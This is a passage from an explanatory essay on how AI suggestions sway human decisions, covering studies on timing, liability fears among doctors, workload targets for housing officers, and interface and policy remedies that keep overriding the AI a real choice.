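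In all these experiments, the suggestions appeared without anyone asking, so participants could reject them but couldn't avoid seeing them. If the suggestions are in a panel that stays closed until someone opens it, people can avoid seeing them too. But once they open it, nothing about the panel protects them from being influenced. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) asked 47 people to write about a short story, sometimes with an AI suggestion in a panel beside the text editor. When the panel contained a complete answer, people's own answers became more like it in wording and tone. An outline had less effect, but the study used it for a different writing task, which may explain the difference.

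### Before or after forming a view

If seeing the AI's offer is enough to influence people, it matters when they see it. In the shopping study described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that an AI summary moved people's attitudes more than twice as far if they read it before the customer reviews. The summary's verdict mattered too. The coefficients of their statistical model give these average shifts towards the verdict, on a five-point scale:

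| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative summary** | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| **Positive summary** | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries may have swayed people more than positive ones partly because people who already liked a product had little room to rate it higher on the scale. But if the pattern holds for other decisions, a panel that opens with "Refuse" could sway a housing officer more than one that opens with "Pay".

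People also seemed unaware of how much the summaries had swayed them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews only 16 percent of the time, although it had swayed them more in about 28 percent of cases. Some of this mismatch may not be a mistake, because being influential is not the same as being helpful. Still, Wang and colleagues make the good point that many warnings are designed to make people more sceptical of AI, but these participants were already sceptical and the summaries swayed them anyway.

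Reading the reviews gave people a chance to correct a first impression. When the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. But everyone in the study had to read both, whereas an officer who opens the AI panel first may never read the documents closely.

The study does not show how late the AI's offer should come. Participants rated the product at every stage, so those who read the summary last had already given two ratings. The summary may have influenced them less because they had read the reviews or because they had already committed to an answer.

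Committing to an answer first can make people resist good advice. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer gained almost nothing from it. Wang and colleagues' task had no right answers, so their results cannot show when less influence leads to better decisions. A sensible compromise may be to let people open the panel after they have looked at the evidence, without making them record an answer first, but none of these studies tested that order separately.

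Forming a view first does not fully protect people from an AI's influence. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers knew was biased. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed, but only 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. Their own judgements also became more biased over the course of the experiment.

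### When ignoring the AI is risky

People at work may have reasons to follow an AI other than believing it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) is the published account of the paediatric trauma study that Gajos described, in which doctors decided more accurately with information and recommendations than with no AI. While designing the system, the researchers interviewed nine emergency physicians, who worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it, especially if the hospital kept its recommendations in the patient's record.

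Some of the 35 clinicians in the later experiment similarly worried that going against the AI might cause distrust within the team and legal trouble. A surgical resident said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", and thought doing so might be harder for junior doctors. Another resident expected it to be difficult but possible, because doctors already have experience disagreeing with test results.

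Gajos puts the problem more strongly in the podcast, saying that doctors would not want the system if its recommendations became part of the permanent record. He says a doctor who overrides the AI gets no reward for being right but gets "doubly punished" for being wrong. The study recorded doctors' fears and did not examine how courts or hospitals treat such cases, but fear of punishment can change a decision even if the punishment would never come.

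A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a doctor and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision, and the doctor believes her own answer is right with probability q. If she follows the AI, she is wrong with probability q. If she overrides it, she is wrong with probability 1 − q. Let the personal cost of a mistake be L if she followed the AI and k × L if she overrode it. Overriding is then the safer choice for her only if:

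**(1 − q) × k × L < q × L, which means q > k / (k + 1)**

If wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly following it would hurt a doctor equally (k = 1), she should trust her own answer whenever she is more than 50 percent sure of it. If wrongly overriding it would hurt her twice as much (k = 2), she needs to be more than 67 percent sure. A doctor who is 60 percent sure can then protect herself by following the AI, even though her own answer is more likely to be right for the patient.

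With a split interface, a cautious doctor can also try to protect herself by leaving the AI panel closed. If the hospital records the AI's advice only when someone opens the panel, she has a reason never to look, and she loses the good advice along with the bad. If the hospital records the advice whether or not she looks, closing the panel doesn't protect her, because a lawyer could later ask why she ignored a warning that was one click away. She would then have to open the panel on every case, so consulting the AI would not be optional in practice.

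Targets can have the same effect without any threat of blame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a housing officer works seven hours a day and takes 20 minutes to decide a claim the usual way, or 8 minutes when starting from the AI's assessment. The officer can decide at most 21 claims a day the usual way, so meeting a higher target would mean starting from the AI's assessment on some of them.

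| Claims the officer must decide each day | Most claims she can decide the usual way |
|---|---|
| **21** | 21 |
| **30** | 15 |
| **40** | 8 |
| **50** | 1 |

The screen and the officer's formal right to ignore the panel are the same in every row. The higher targets also discourage checking. An officer who opens the panel and then reads all the documents properly will take longer than 20 minutes, so she falls behind faster than if she had never opened it.

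A time limit on each case favours whichever is quicker, using the AI or deciding without it. In the trauma experiment, each case was a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half. The AI's recommendation appeared only at the end of the report, and clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish answering. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to come with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. If the recommendation had been on the screen from the start, the same deadline might have pushed people towards the AI.

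### Keeping the choice real

One way to address the problem of blame is not to record advice that nobody asked for. The most reliable method is to have the software produce no assessment until someone opens the panel, so an unopened panel leaves nothing to compare with the person's decision. But then the office won't learn which mistakes the AI would have caught. To find out, it could later run the AI on a sample of old claims, with the officers' names removed, and use the results only to judge the system.

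This protects people who leave the panel closed, but not someone who opens it, disagrees and turns out to be wrong. Deleting the advice in those cases too would make disagreement safer, but it could harm the people the decisions affect. If an officer refused a claim because the AI misread a payslip, the tenant needs to know about the error to challenge the refusal. The case for keeping advice is therefore much stronger when someone read it than when nobody opened it.

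An employer can also try to remove the extra penalty for overriding the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* calls for clear policies on the authority and legal protection of people who use such systems, preferably written with their help. It also suggests that members of a team may need different rules. A policy could, for example, judge a doctor's decision by the evidence and reasons she had at the time, whether or not she agreed with the AI. This would bring k closer to 1 in the hospital's own investigations. The policy would not bind a court, so some of the fear would probably remain.

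Protecting people from influence they do not notice is harder, especially since warnings did not work in the writing experiments. Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing, but the trial was too small to show whether the editor changes what people write. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest showing people, after they make a judgement, which source influenced them most.

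An AI that offers evidence instead of a verdict still influences decisions. Clinicians in the trauma study had fewer concerns about the display that only summarised information, and one expected it to be "pretty objective". But a summary can emphasise the wrong finding, and this one did not show which examinations the team had yet to do. The researchers suggest also displaying the missing information, which would give doctors a reason to wait or look further.

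Targets are the simplest problem to fix. The office can base them on how long the usual route takes, which in the example means 21 claims a day. Officers who use the AI would then have time to check its output or to spend on difficult claims. But an office that bought the software to get through 40 claims a day would give up most of the gain it paid for.
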